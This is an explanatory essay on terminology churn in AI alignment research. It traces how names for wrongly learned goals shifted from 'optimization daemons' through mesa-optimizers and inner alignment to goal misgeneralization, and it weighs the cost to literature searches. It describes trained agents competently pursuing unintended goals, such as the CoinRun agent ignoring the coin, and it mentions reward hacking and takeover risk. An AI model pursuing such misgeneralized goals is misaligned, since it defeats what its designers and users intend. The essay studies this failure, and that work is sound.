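# The costs of changing terminology in AI alignment for newcomers and for the continuity of the literature

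## What is terminological churn, and why is it common in alignment?

Terminological churn is repeated change in a field's vocabulary, as researchers rename ideas, split one term into two, or give existing words new meanings. AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, is young and its vocabulary is unsettled. Researchers usually change a term because the earlier wording confused somebody. Even a helpful change can make older papers harder to find and connect, and people who learned the old word have to learn another.

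Even the name "AI alignment" has changed in meaning. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, write that the phrase first appeared around 2016, in research on the dangers of highly advanced future systems, and that academic and industry researchers later picked it up. By 2022 OpenAI was describing language models as not aligned with their users because the models' answers could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals that share the name. Task Reliability means that a system does what people want. Social Judiciousness means that it does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Takeover Avoidance concerns the risk that powerful future systems might optimise for undesirable effects and escape human control. These ideals can conflict. Stopping a model from inventing facts makes it more reliable,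 but a researcher who fears takeover may object to making a model more competent without specific countermeasures.

### Four kinds of change

Renaming gives an unchanged concept a new word, as when airlines replaced "stewardess" with "flight attendant". Splitting replaces one term with two or more to mark a distinction the old term did not make, as when doctors divided diabetes into type 1 and type 2, which need different treatment. Redefinition changes the meaning of an existing word, either on purpose, as when astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 and excluded Pluto, or by drift, as when "computer" stopped meaning a person who calculates. Coining creates a word, such as "podcast", for something that had none.

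These kinds of change overlap. A writer who tries to split a term has only renamed it if there turns out to be no real distinction, and a writer who coins a term has in effect renamed a concept if someone in another field had already named it. Readers can't tell from the words alone which has happened, because that depends on the concepts.

### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists have long had names for the mistakes that follow. In 1904 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike complained that people reason about "college students" as one thing, although the term covers part-time and full-time students, natives and foreigners, first-years and graduates. Using a label he took from a Professor Aikins, he called this the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things differ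 because their names differ. Kelley estimated that, in school testing, "intelligence" and "achievement" were about 90 per cent the same thing. He thought a writer could properly use both words to draw a fine distinction, provided that the remaining 10 per cent was really the subject.

Both errors are still common in psychology. In *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, Wulff and Mata (2025) illustrate jangle with "grit" and "conscientiousness", two labels for a measure with items such as "I finish whatever I begin". For jingle, *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* counts 15 different tests named "job satisfaction scale" in a single test database.

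Renaming a concept can lead to the jangle fallacy. Someone who meets the old word in one paper and the new word in another will tend to assume they name two concepts, unless the later paper includes a bridging note, a sentence explaining how the new term relates to the older ones. Redefining a term can lead to the jingle fallacy, because the word looks the same in a 2016 paper and a 2026 paper and nothing on the page shows that its meaning has changed. Splitting a term can lead to either fallacy. If one of the new terms keeps the old word, people may read the narrower sense into older papers that used the word more broadly; if both terms are new, people may not realise that the older papers are about the same subject. Coining a word leads to the jangle fallacy when an equivalent already existed.

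People trying to reduce churn are likely to treat surplus names as the whole problem. *Beyond redundancy* describes this bias in psychology, where jangle has received more attention than jingle, partly because standard statistical tools can detect redundant measures. People may then dismiss a real difference as needless proliferation.

Machine-learning researchers have long complained about jingle, though mostly without using the word. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) borrowed Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for terms that combine several meanings. One of its examples is "interpretability", which has no agreed meaning, so papers that seem to be in dialogue may be discussing different concepts. "Misalignment" has the same problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that some writers use it to mean a deviation from a specified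 target, whether or not harm results, while others also include behaviour that harms individuals or society. A system that harms the public by doing exactly what its developer intended is misaligned only in the broader sense. "Misalignment" is therefore an overloaded term, a word in current use with several meanings that lead to different conclusions.

### Tabooing a disputed word

One remedy for overloaded terms doesn't require changing the vocabulary. Yudkowsky (2008) described it in *Taboo Your Words*, on what is now LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. The name comes from a party game in which players must describe a word without saying it. People who disagree over a word temporarily stop using it and its short synonyms, and each says instead what test a thing must pass for the word to apply. If they disagree about part of a replacement, they taboo that too.

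The standard example in *Taboo Your Words* is a tree that falls in a deserted forest. Albert says that it makes a sound and Barry says that it does not. Without the word "sound", Albert says that the fall generates acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it generates no auditory experience, and neither has reason to deny the other's claim. The procedure can also uncover an unnoticed disagreement. Albert and Barry might both call Socrates "human" while Albert expects hemlock to kill him and Barry does not. Yudkowsky suspected a similar hidden disagreement about "Artificial Intelligence". A group of futurists might agree that it would arrive within thirty years, but turn out to expect quite different things once they had to describe them.

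Philosophers have a similar procedure, which *Rationalist Taboo* identifies as "unpacking." The speaker must expand a contentious term into its component concepts and may not replace it with a synonym.

Tabooing a word doesn't require inventing a new one, and Yudkowsky explicitly warns against doing so. People do it anyway because they want short names for the things they have distinguished. Once Albert and Barry have separated vibrations from experiences, they will want a name for each, and "auditory experience" is short enough to serve as one. If a writer uses it throughout a paper, it becomes a term, and the temporary ban on "sound" has led to a permanent split in terminology. Spelling out the description each time would prevent this, but it would take more space and patience. Yudkowsky admits that tabooing takes more effort than defining one's terms. He also thinks it works far better,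 but he presents this as his opinion and offers no comparison to support it.

### Why alignment terms keep changing

Alignment researchers developed many of their concepts before they had systems to test them on. Jha and colleagues trace the worry about machines taking control to Alan Turing in 1951, and its modern development to the 2000s and 2010s. Writers in those years were reasoning about machines far beyond any that existed, so they couldn't use experiments to settle what a term meant. When capable language models arrived, researchers concerned with takeover had to study proxies, features of present systems that stand in for the danger they fear. The same name can easily end up referring to both the proxy and the original concern. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) finds a comparable gap between public and technical usage. In policy debate, "alignment" suggests moral harmony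 between machines and human values, while in practice it usually refers to something much narrower, such as training a model on people's preferences. When a word has both a broad and a narrow meaning, sooner or later someone will propose a better word for one of them.

Alignment research is also split between online forums and academic conferences. On a forum, an author can introduce a term the day she thinks of it, and readers will argue about it in the comments. A conference paper goes through reviewers, who may know the idea under another name. LessWrong's tag page *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* collects forum disputes over words that go back some fifteen years. One post objects to "slow" takeoff as a name for a transition to very powerful AI that might be faster than the alternative. Another asks readers to separate "product alignment" from "superintelligence alignment", and a third concerns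 confusion over "reward hacking", roughly the case where a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. These posts are good evidence that forum writers argue openly about their vocabulary, but they don't show how often the results reach conference papers, so the claim that split publication causes churn remains an inference. The history of the term "AI alignment" gives it some support, because the phrase began in a small research community and acquired further meanings as academics and companies took it up.

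Alignment appears to have no body with the authority to settle what its terms mean. Astronomers could exclude Pluto from the planets because the International Astronomical Union votes on definitions and most astronomers accept the result. The nearest evidence comes from the neighbouring field of AI security. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked clarifying terminology ninth among the field's most cost-effective projects. According to the report, "alignment", "control" and "trustworthiness" all vary in meaning between communities, and significant gaps remain despite efforts to clarify them. The report proposes workshops, surveys of usage and a living glossary that would record coexisting definitions, but not a single official vocabulary. It cautions that standardising too early can suppress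 valuable diversity of approach, and that some disputes about words are really about assumptions or goals, which a glossary won't resolve. The lack of an authority is therefore a cause of churn, but it is not clearly a defect.

AI systems change faster than the words for them. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* observes that people now call a system misaligned when it exhibits unintended behaviour, and links this newer wording to a shift in practice from debugging code before release to managing large systems after it. *Rigor in AI* (2025) notes that many AI terms carry over meanings from human life or other disciplines that do not fit AI systems, which gives careful researchers a reason to replace them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that machines have concepts humans lack, so people will need new words to understand and control the machines. If that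 is right, discovery will require some new terms, and keeping the vocabulary stable would mean leaving some things unnamed.

### A cost paid once and a cost paid again

Complaints about jargon often conflate the work of learning a field's vocabulary with the work of keeping up when it changes. Newcomers to any technical field would have to learn its vocabulary even if no term ever changed, but each reader does this only once and gets shorter, more exact papers in return. Every change in vocabulary then makes more work, for working researchers as well as newcomers.

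Suppose a field has 100 terms and each takes 15 minutes to learn. A newcomer needs 25 hours to learn them all. If the field replaces ten terms a year, everyone who already knows the vocabulary needs another two and a half hours a year to keep up. Someone who arrives after five years and wants to read the older papers has up to 50 retired terms to learn as well as the 100 current ones, which would take up to another 12.5 hours if retired terms take as long to learn as current ones. This should take much less time if someone has recorded which old terms correspond to which new ones. Otherwise, each reader must work that out alone, which is a form of research debt, meaning explanatory work that a field has left undone.

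### Three ideas from machine learning

Many of alignment's disputed terms describe ways in which learning goes wrong, and understanding them requires a little knowledge of machine learning. A learning system contains many adjustable numbers. Rather than writing its behaviour line by line, its programmers choose a training objective, which is a formula that scores behaviour, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers step by step to improve the score.

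In reinforcement learning, the score comes from reward, a number that the training process assigns to the system's actions. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. The designers choose the reward as a stand-in for what they want, and they can choose badly. Even if a system earns high reward in training, the finished system may not pursue reward itself.

The training distribution is the set of situations that training examples are drawn from, along with how often each occurs. Behaviour outside the distribution is what the system does in situations that training left out. Let D be the training distribution and R(s, a) the reward for action a in situation s. A policy π selects an action π(s) in each situation, and training is meant to increase J(π), the average of R(s, π(s)) over situations drawn from D. Two policies that act the same way in every situation in D have the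 same J, however differently they act elsewhere, so the training objective does not favour either one.

A delivery robot might be trained in a building where the loading bay is always behind a green door, with a reward of 1 for each arrival at the bay. In that building, "go to the loading bay" and "go to the green door" earn the same reward. If the robot learned the rule about the door and is then moved to a building where the green door leads to the canteen, it will still navigate efficiently around furniture and staff, but it will deliver its parcels to the canteen. In that case, the robot learned the wrong goal even though its designers rewarded the right thing, a problem that alignment researchers came to discuss as inner alignment.

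## How did the names for wrongly learned goals change?

Between about 2016 and 2022, alignment researchers called the delivery robot's problem, or parts of it, "optimization daemons", "inner misalignment", "objective robustness failure" and "goal misgeneralization". The last change, from "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralization", was close to a plain renaming, but the earlier ones also changed what the concept covered. "Inner alignment" and "outer alignment" each came to have two meanings.

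### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

The earliest of these names, "optimization daemons", comes from an entry of that title in Arbital, an online encyclopedia. A later entry, LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, dates the Arbital entry to "probably" 2016 and traces a similar idea to a 2003 message by Wei Dai. The Arbital entry describes a process that searches so hard for something with a high score that what it finds can pursue goals of its own. Natural selection is the standard example. It favoured DNA that replicated well, and in one case this produced brains that could plan. The brains' goals at first coincided with reproduction, but diverged from it once people began to create and share ideas. Arbital calls humans daemons of natural selection. The worry for AI is that an advanced system might tune one of its internal parts until that part became a daemon and took over, with a goal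 that had only happened to coincide with the original one.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed replacing "daemon" with "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word that they give as the opposite of "meta". They thought the daemon framework was potentially misleading, and objected that the word still carried human connotations from its origin in discussions about humans and evolution.

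The new word came with a stricter definition. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A system doesn't qualify by its behaviour alone. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, so the optimizer in that case is the person who designed it. In machine learning, the training procedure is the base optimizer because it searches for good settings of the network's adjustable numbers. If it finds a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer.

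The encyclopedias on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, treated the change as a renaming. The Alignment Forum's entry *mesa optimization* includes a note that earlier work called the concept "Inner Optimizer" or "Optimization Daemons". The revision history of LessWrong's entry *mesa optimization* shows that an editor replaced "daemons" with "mesa-optimizers" in one sentence and left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

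Replacing "daemon" with "mesa-optimizer" is harmless for most purposes, but the two words don't mean quite the same thing. Arbital applied "daemon" especially to optimizers that were powerful or misaligned, whereas a mesa-optimizer may be weak and may have exactly the right goal. Humans are also harder to classify under the new term. They were Arbital's defining example of a daemon, but Hubinger and colleagues used them only as an analogy, which they did not expect to survive intense scrutiny. In later forum discussion, Hubinger said humans probably counted as mesa-optimizers but were not a central example, and another researcher thought the definition excluded them.

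### Inner and outer alignment

Hubinger and colleagues also divided the alignment problem into two parts. The base objective is the criterion that the training procedure uses to choose between possible systems. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected reward. A mesa-optimizer's internal search follows its own criterion, the mesa-objective, which programmers do not specify directly. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The inner problem is called "inner" because its gap is entirely within the machine learning system, while the outer gap is between the system and the people outside it.

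In 2018 Leike and colleagues had already named a closely related gap, the "reward-result gap", between the reward used in training and the reward that a system's behaviour seems to aim at. Researchers can try to infer the second reward through inverse reinforcement learning, which reasons backwards from actions to a reward that would explain them. Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioral objective" for what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, but only a mesa-optimizer has a mesa-objective. Inner misalignment was therefore one kind of reward-result gap, caused by a search inside the learned system.

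That definition is narrow, but the 2019 paper also describes the danger more loosely. It calls a mesa-optimizer "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. In a new setting, such a system's capabilities "might generalize while its objective does not". Some readers took this description as the meaning of inner misalignment, so that the term no longer required an internal search. The green-door robot fits the description whether it plans its route or follows a long list of learned reactions.

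The paper's 23-entry glossary includes both "inner alignment" and "internal alignment". A system is internally aligned if it has absorbed the base objective into its own, and corrigibly aligned if its objective points to what it has learned about the base objective. Both are ways of achieving inner alignment, so a reader who confuses "internal" with "inner" will mistake one way of achieving it for the whole problem.

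### Hubinger's definitions of 2020

By 2020 Hubinger had seen enough confusion about "inner" and "outer" to publish a new set of definitions. Slightly simplified, they are:

- Impact alignment: the agent takes no action that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic.
- Intent alignment: the best possible policy for the agent's behavioral objective would be impact aligned.
- Outer alignment: every model that performed optimally on the training objective, with perfect training and unlimited data, would be intent aligned.
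- Objective robustness: the best possible policy for the agent's behavioral objective would be aligned with the base objective.
- Capability robustness: the agent performs well on its behavioral objective even outside the training distribution.
- Inner alignment: the best possible policy for a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective would be aligned with the base objective.

Hubinger chose the definitions so that three implications would hold:

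- inner alignment → objective robustness
- outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment
- intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

Inner alignment implies objective robustness because a mesa-optimizer's behaviour comes from its mesa-objective. If the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective, the goal of the optimizer's behaviour should agree with it too. With outer alignment as well, the base objective measures what people care about, so the agent aims at that. It may still blunder in an unfamiliar situation unless it is also capability robust. These implications do not hold in reverse. For example, an agent with no internal search can be objective robust, and even impact aligned, without being inner aligned.

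The new definitions changed the meaning of some existing terms. "Outer alignment" had meant a match between an objective and the programmers' intentions, but it came to mean a claim about how ideally trained models would behave. Hubinger also separated two senses of "inner alignment" because people were using one term for both. He kept the term for the narrow sense and called the looser one "objective robustness". He stated that inner and outer alignment together are not enough for impact alignment, because a system with both may still lack capability robustness.

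Readers soon found problems with Hubinger's definitions. One pointed out that he had defined intent alignment and outer alignment in terms of each other, and Hubinger reworded intent alignment to remove the circularity. A reviewer whose own articles were heavily mathematical found the definitions confusing without mathematics, and wanted Hubinger to make them precise in at least a toy model. The reviewer tested them on a well-meaning AI researcher who unknowingly builds a dangerous AI. This researcher is intent aligned but causes a catastrophe, so according to the last implication, they must lack capability robustness. The reviewer could not see in what sense that was true. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, welcomed the clarification but said that he usually used the terms differently. He expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no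 clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness.

### The CoinRun agent and a second meaning of "outer alignment"

This was all theory until researchers trained an agent that visibly learned the wrong goal. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) announced the result on LessWrong in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave a fuller account in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where jbkjr appears under his own name, Jack Koch.

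CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the resulting agents were much better at pursuing the coin.

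"The end of the level" is too simple a description of what the agent had learned to pursue. The agent had two trained parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The critic's estimates fit the goal "reach the wall", while the actor's behavior fits "move right", so it isn't obvious what anyone looking for a single mesa-objective should have picked.

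Koch and Langosco called the result an objective robustness failure. They avoided "inner misalignment" because many people associated it with mesa-optimization and might have taken the experiment as the first demonstration of a mesa-optimizer, although nobody had shown that the agent ran an internal search. The precaution only partly worked. Neel Nanda's comment, the top-scoring one on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, praised the work and hoped for "more empirical work around inner alignment". A newsletter summary joined objective robustness, inner alignment and mesa-optimization with slashes, as if they were one topic.

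In a separate 2021 discussion of terminology, the CoinRun researchers contrasted two ways of dividing up the problem. The objective-focused approach, which follows Hubinger, divides it into whether the training objective is right and whether the model actually pursues it. The generalization-focused approach, which they credited to Shah, divides it into how the model behaves on the training distribution and whether it behaves acceptably everywhere else. In this second approach, a model's goals matter only so far as they help predict its behaviour.

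"Outer alignment" means different things in the objective-focused and generalization-focused approaches. In the objective-focused approach, it is a property of the training objective and covers situations that never came up in training. In the generalization-focused approach, it requires only that the model do what people want on the training distribution, so it depends on the objective, the data, the training set-up and the model together. For example, suppose CoinRun's designers had instead rewarded the agent for touching the end wall, in levels where the coin always lay beside it. An agent that scored perfectly would run past a coin placed anywhere else, so this reward is not outer aligned in the objective-focused sense. But the agent would still end up at the coin every time during training, which is enough for outer alignment in the generalization-focused sense.

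One argument for the generalization-focused approach is that the idea of a behavioral objective is flawed. If inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an agent acts optimally, the objective it recovers just redescribes what the agent does. Every agent then performs perfectly on its own behavioral objective, so none can lack capability robustness. If the method allows for mistakes, somebody has to decide which actions were mistakes and which reflected unusual preferences, and it is very unclear how. Observing only a limited sample of behavior doesn't help, because many objectives will fit it. The researchers concluded that failures lie on a spectrum, from systems that become inept in a new setting to systems that stay competent but pursue the wrong thing. They also noted that the scores an objective assigns outside the training distribution never affect training.

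The researchers still saw a use for the objective-focused approach if future models plan around internal goals that people can learn to read. Shah strongly preferred the generalization-focused approach, but he warned readers not to count his preference as independent support, because the researchers had taken their description of the approach from his talks and comments.

The CoinRun agent's classification depends on the vocabulary. Under the 2019 definitions, it shows a reward-result gap but is not a confirmed case of inner misalignment, because there is no evidence that it is a daemon or a mesa-optimizer. Under Hubinger's 2020 definitions, its reward was outer aligned, at least within the game, and the agent was capability robust but not objective robust. Under the generalization-focused approach, the agent is also outer aligned, because it collected its coins in training, and its failure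 falls at the competent end of the spectrum. In the loose sense of the term, its failure is inner misalignment.

Several researchers wanted to make the broad sense of "inner alignment failure" the official one. One suggested that the term should cover every objective robustness failure, with "mesa-optimization failure" for the narrow case. Koch wanted the community to agree on something similar, but kept to Hubinger's usage in the meantime to avoid adding to the confusion. In another thread, a commenter who had defended the narrow definition began to think it was too late to keep it, because "high status people" were using the broad one.

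Another forum writer tried to clear up the vocabulary by combining the two approaches in one diagram. The writer coined "on-distribution alignment" for what the generalization-focused approach called outer alignment. The same post renamed impact alignment "behavioral alignment" and redefined objective robustness to require only acceptable generalization.

### Goal misgeneralization

At first the CoinRun research kept its old name at academic venues too. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey presented it at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning as a study of "objective robustness failures", under the title *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The full paper appeared at the same conference a year later with "goal misgeneralization" in its title, the clearest renaming in the series, and Langosco and colleagues noted the change in the paper. They adopted the new term,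 which Shah had proposed, to avoid having two terms for the same phenomenon and to prevent confusion with reward misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing. The old name probably invited that confusion because "objective" can mean either the reward function or whatever the agent pursues.

Langosco and colleagues also defined the concept formally. A trajectory, τ, is the sequence of situations and actions in one run. The first probability, p_agt(τ), is the chance that a system pursuing some goal produces τ, averaged over the possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is the chance that a system simply following some fixed rule of behaviour produces τ, averaged over the possible rules. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

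They tried the definition on a small grid maze. One policy kept going to the place where the goal had been during training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so the diagnosis for CoinRun relies on the behavioural tests.

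Whether a case counts as goal misgeneralization can also depend on what the designers wanted. In another of the experiments, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way. The training reward fits both a goal of reaching lines and a goal of reaching yellow things, so choosing the gem is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the first, but not if they wanted the second.

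Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the term to every kind of learning system. One of their examples, which involved no reinforcement learning, used the language model Gopher. They gave it ten sample dialogues about algebra problems, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asked the user for the missing values before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?" It had learned to always ask the user a question.

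Their definition is stricter in one respect, because it also requires the system to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. This means roughly that a little further tuning would make it do the task well. If the system isn't capable, they call the case a capability failure. The CoinRun agent very likely meets this condition, since it can already run and jump through a level. The experiments with randomly placed coins don't show whether it does, because Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents for them instead of briefly retraining the original one.

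The two 2022 papers disagree about how the new term relates to the old ones. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization, while Langosco and colleagues treat them as distinct. The 2019 definition supports Langosco and colleagues, because a mesa-optimizer can have the right objective, in which case no goal has misgeneralized. Shah and colleagues also use "inner misalignment" and "goal misgeneralization" as equivalents. The CoinRun researchers had avoided the first term about a year earlier, and Shah had supplied the second as the new name for what they had found.

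"Inner" and "outer" stayed in use, and people kept objecting to them. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises an essay in which Alex Turner criticises the strategy behind the division. That strategy is to capture what people want in a training objective, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argues that each step contains a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. He objects to the concepts, so better names would not resolve his objection.

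*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* attributes the confusion to a change in what people apply the terms to. Outer alignment once meant writing down a reward that captures all of human values. For an AI that only answers questions, a reward for correct answers seems good enough, although it leaves out nearly all of those values.

### The terms compared

| Term | Source and date | Meaning | Relation to other terms |
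|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization daemon | Arbital, probably 2016 | An optimizer that arises when another process optimises hard | Near-synonym of "mesa-optimizer" |
| Reward-result gap | Leike and colleagues, 2018 | A difference between the training reward and what behaviour seems to aim at | Real distinction: wider than narrow inner misalignment, which is one cause of it |
| Mesa-optimizer | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | A learned system that runs its own search for an explicit objective | Near-synonym of "daemon", with a stricter definition |
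| Inner alignment, narrow sense | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019; revised by Hubinger, 2020 | A mesa-optimizer's objective agrees with the training objective | Real distinction: applies only to mesa-optimizers |
| Inner alignment, loose sense | Forum usage by 2021; Shah and colleagues, 2022 | The learned goal agrees with the training objective, with or without an internal search | Synonym of "objective robustness"; shares only its name with the narrow sense |
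| Outer alignment, objective-focused | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019; revised by Hubinger, 2020 | The training objective captures what people want | Real distinction from both senses of "inner alignment" |
| Outer alignment, generalization-focused | Terminology discussion, 2021 | The model does what people want on the training distribution | Real distinction: same name as the objective-focused sense, different test |
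| Capability robustness | Hubinger, 2020 | The system stays competent outside the training distribution | Distinct from objective robustness, though the boundary is unclear |
| Objective robustness | Hubinger, 2020 | What the system's behaviour aims at agrees with the training objective | Real distinction: wider than narrow inner alignment |
| Objective robustness failure | jbkjr and Langosco, 2021 | The system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal | True synonym of "goal misgeneralization" |
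| Goal misgeneralization | Langosco and colleagues, 2022 | The same failure, with a formal definition for reinforcement learning | True synonym of "objective robustness failure" |
| Goal misgeneralization, extended | Shah and colleagues, 2022 | The same failure in any learning system that could have pursued the intended goal | Near-synonym: wider in scope, with an added capability condition |

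## Does renaming break the links between older and newer papers?

Anyone who wants to read everything about wrongly learned goals now has to know several names for them, and can miss or misunderstand older work in three ways. In a search failure, someone searches for one name and doesn't find the papers that use another. In a citation failure, an author knows the older work but doesn't cite it, so readers of the new paper don't learn about it. In a reading failure, someone finds an older paper but misunderstands it because a word in it has since changed its meaning. Better search doesn't fix the second problem, since the author has already found the older work, and citing a paper doesn't stop readers from misunderstanding its terms.

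### Why one name is rarely enough

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. Four of the researchers had reported a similar result in 1983, in a study that included cooking recipes. Durusau, who blogs about indexing, quotes their finding that random pairs of people used the same word only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. The 1987 paper also simulated a system that recognised only one word for each thing, the one its designer favoured. Its users would fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time in many common situations.

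An invented example shows where such figures come from. Suppose 30 per cent of people call a thing by its most popular name, 20 per cent by the next, and 15 and 10 per cent by the two after that. The other 25 per cent divide equally among five rarer names. Two people picked at random will choose the same name with probability 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 5 × 0.05² = 0.175. A designer who labels the thing with her own favourite word will therefore match the name used by 17.5 per cent of users, on average. If she finds out the most popular name and uses that, she will match 30 per cent. If she accepts any of the four most popular names, she will match 75 per cent.

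Furnas and colleagues recommended the last of these methods, which they called aliasing. In a passage that Durusau quotes, they report that alias lists and similar indexes can make success rates three to five times higher.

The 80 to 90 per cent failure rate does not apply to alignment. The people in these studies named things without training, whereas researchers learn their terms from each other and should agree far more often. Modern search engines also search the full text of a paper, not just a single label. But aliases are still useful, because people who know a thing by one name won't search for it by another, however well chosen.

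### What a search by name would find

Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 papers discuss one concept, 60 of them under name A and 40 under later names. If a fifth of the 40 also mention A, a search for A returns 60 + 8 = 68 papers. If all 40 include a bridging note that mentions A, it returns all 100. In general, if a is the share of papers that use the old name and m is the share of the others that mention it, the search returns a + (1 − a)m of the literature, a fraction information scientists call recall.

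Newcomers are more likely to know the new name than the old one. Suppose 60 older papers call an idea A and all 40 later papers call it B. A search for B finds only the 40 later papers, because the older ones appeared before anyone had coined B. Bridging notes don't raise that number, but a newcomer who reads one learns that the idea used to be called A and can then find all 100 papers by searching for A.

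Even a few notes mentioning the old name, A, would help. If eight of the 40 papers mention it and she reads five at random, she has about a 69 per cent chance of seeing it. She still has to recognise it as a name for the same idea, and a passing mention may not make that clear.

### Literatures that never meet

The information scientist Don Swanson showed what people can miss when two groups of papers have no links between them. In 1986 he argued that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels, usually in the fingers and toes, narrow too much in the cold. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's disease. Together the articles suggested a treatment, but no citations linked the two groups.

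In 1989 Swanson reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had since tested fish oil in a controlled trial with 32 patients. They concluded that it "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". The trial was small and the conclusion cautious, but by Swanson's account nobody had proposed the treatment before him.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures complementary if together they reveal something useful that neither reveals alone. They call the two isolated if neither cites the other and no other article cites both.

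The fish oil case is evidence of what can be lost when literatures are unconnected, but it isn't evidence that renaming disconnects them, because nobody had renamed anything. Fish oil and Raynaud's disease are different subjects, and someone had to infer the connection between them, whereas one sentence can connect an old name with a new one.

Swanson's discovery does suggest one way a change of vocabulary could do harm. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated it with statistics on how often words appeared in MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, and in how many records. Such statistics can link two literatures only through words that both use, such as the names of the blood changes. If one group of researchers had renamed those changes, the link would have been much harder to detect. A bridging note might not have helped, because authors write such notes about connections they already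 know of.

### Ten recent works on goal misgeneralization

Both of the 2022 papers that established the term "goal misgeneralization" discuss mesa-optimization, so alignment's older and newer papers are not isolated from each other in Swanson and Smalheiser's sense. Of ten works from 2025 and 2026 that discuss goal misgeneralization, four name or cite the older research on inner alignment and mesa-optimization. The other six do not mention inner alignment where they discuss goal misgeneralization. This group is small and hand-picked, so it gives only a first indication of whether later authors keep up the connection.

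Of the four, only *AI Deception* (2025) shows how inner alignment relates to goal misgeneralization. It puts the inner alignment problem and mesa-optimization under the heading "Goal Misgeneralization", which is close to the view Shah and colleagues took in 2022.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) connects the vocabularies by equating goal misspecification, in which designers train an AI on the wrong objective, with an "outer alignment" failure. It cites Hubinger and colleagues for the term "outer alignment".

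The link is harder to see in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and tested whether it had learned to go to the corner instead. Their section on related work traces the concept to Paul Christiano, who used yet another early name in 2018 when he distinguished "benign" failures, in which a system becomes inept in a new situation, from "malign" ones, in which it competently pursues the wrong objective. An appendix credits the idea for the maze to a 2019 post by Hubinger and describes it as a way of inducing goal misgeneralization, a term that researchers adopted only later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had evidently found the older work and translated it into the new vocabulary, but a reader has to look in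 the reference list to notice that the post is titled "Towards an empirical investigation of inner alignment".

Their paper also shows how useful an intact link can be. Langosco and colleagues had found that the CoinRun agent did much better when 2 per cent of its training levels had a randomly placed coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had tried smaller percentages in CoinRun, and in their own environments they varied the proportion of levels that revealed the intended goal. With standard training, the mouse in the corner maze kept misgeneralizing until about 10 per cent of the levels did so. The two results are easy to compare because both papers use the same name for the failure.

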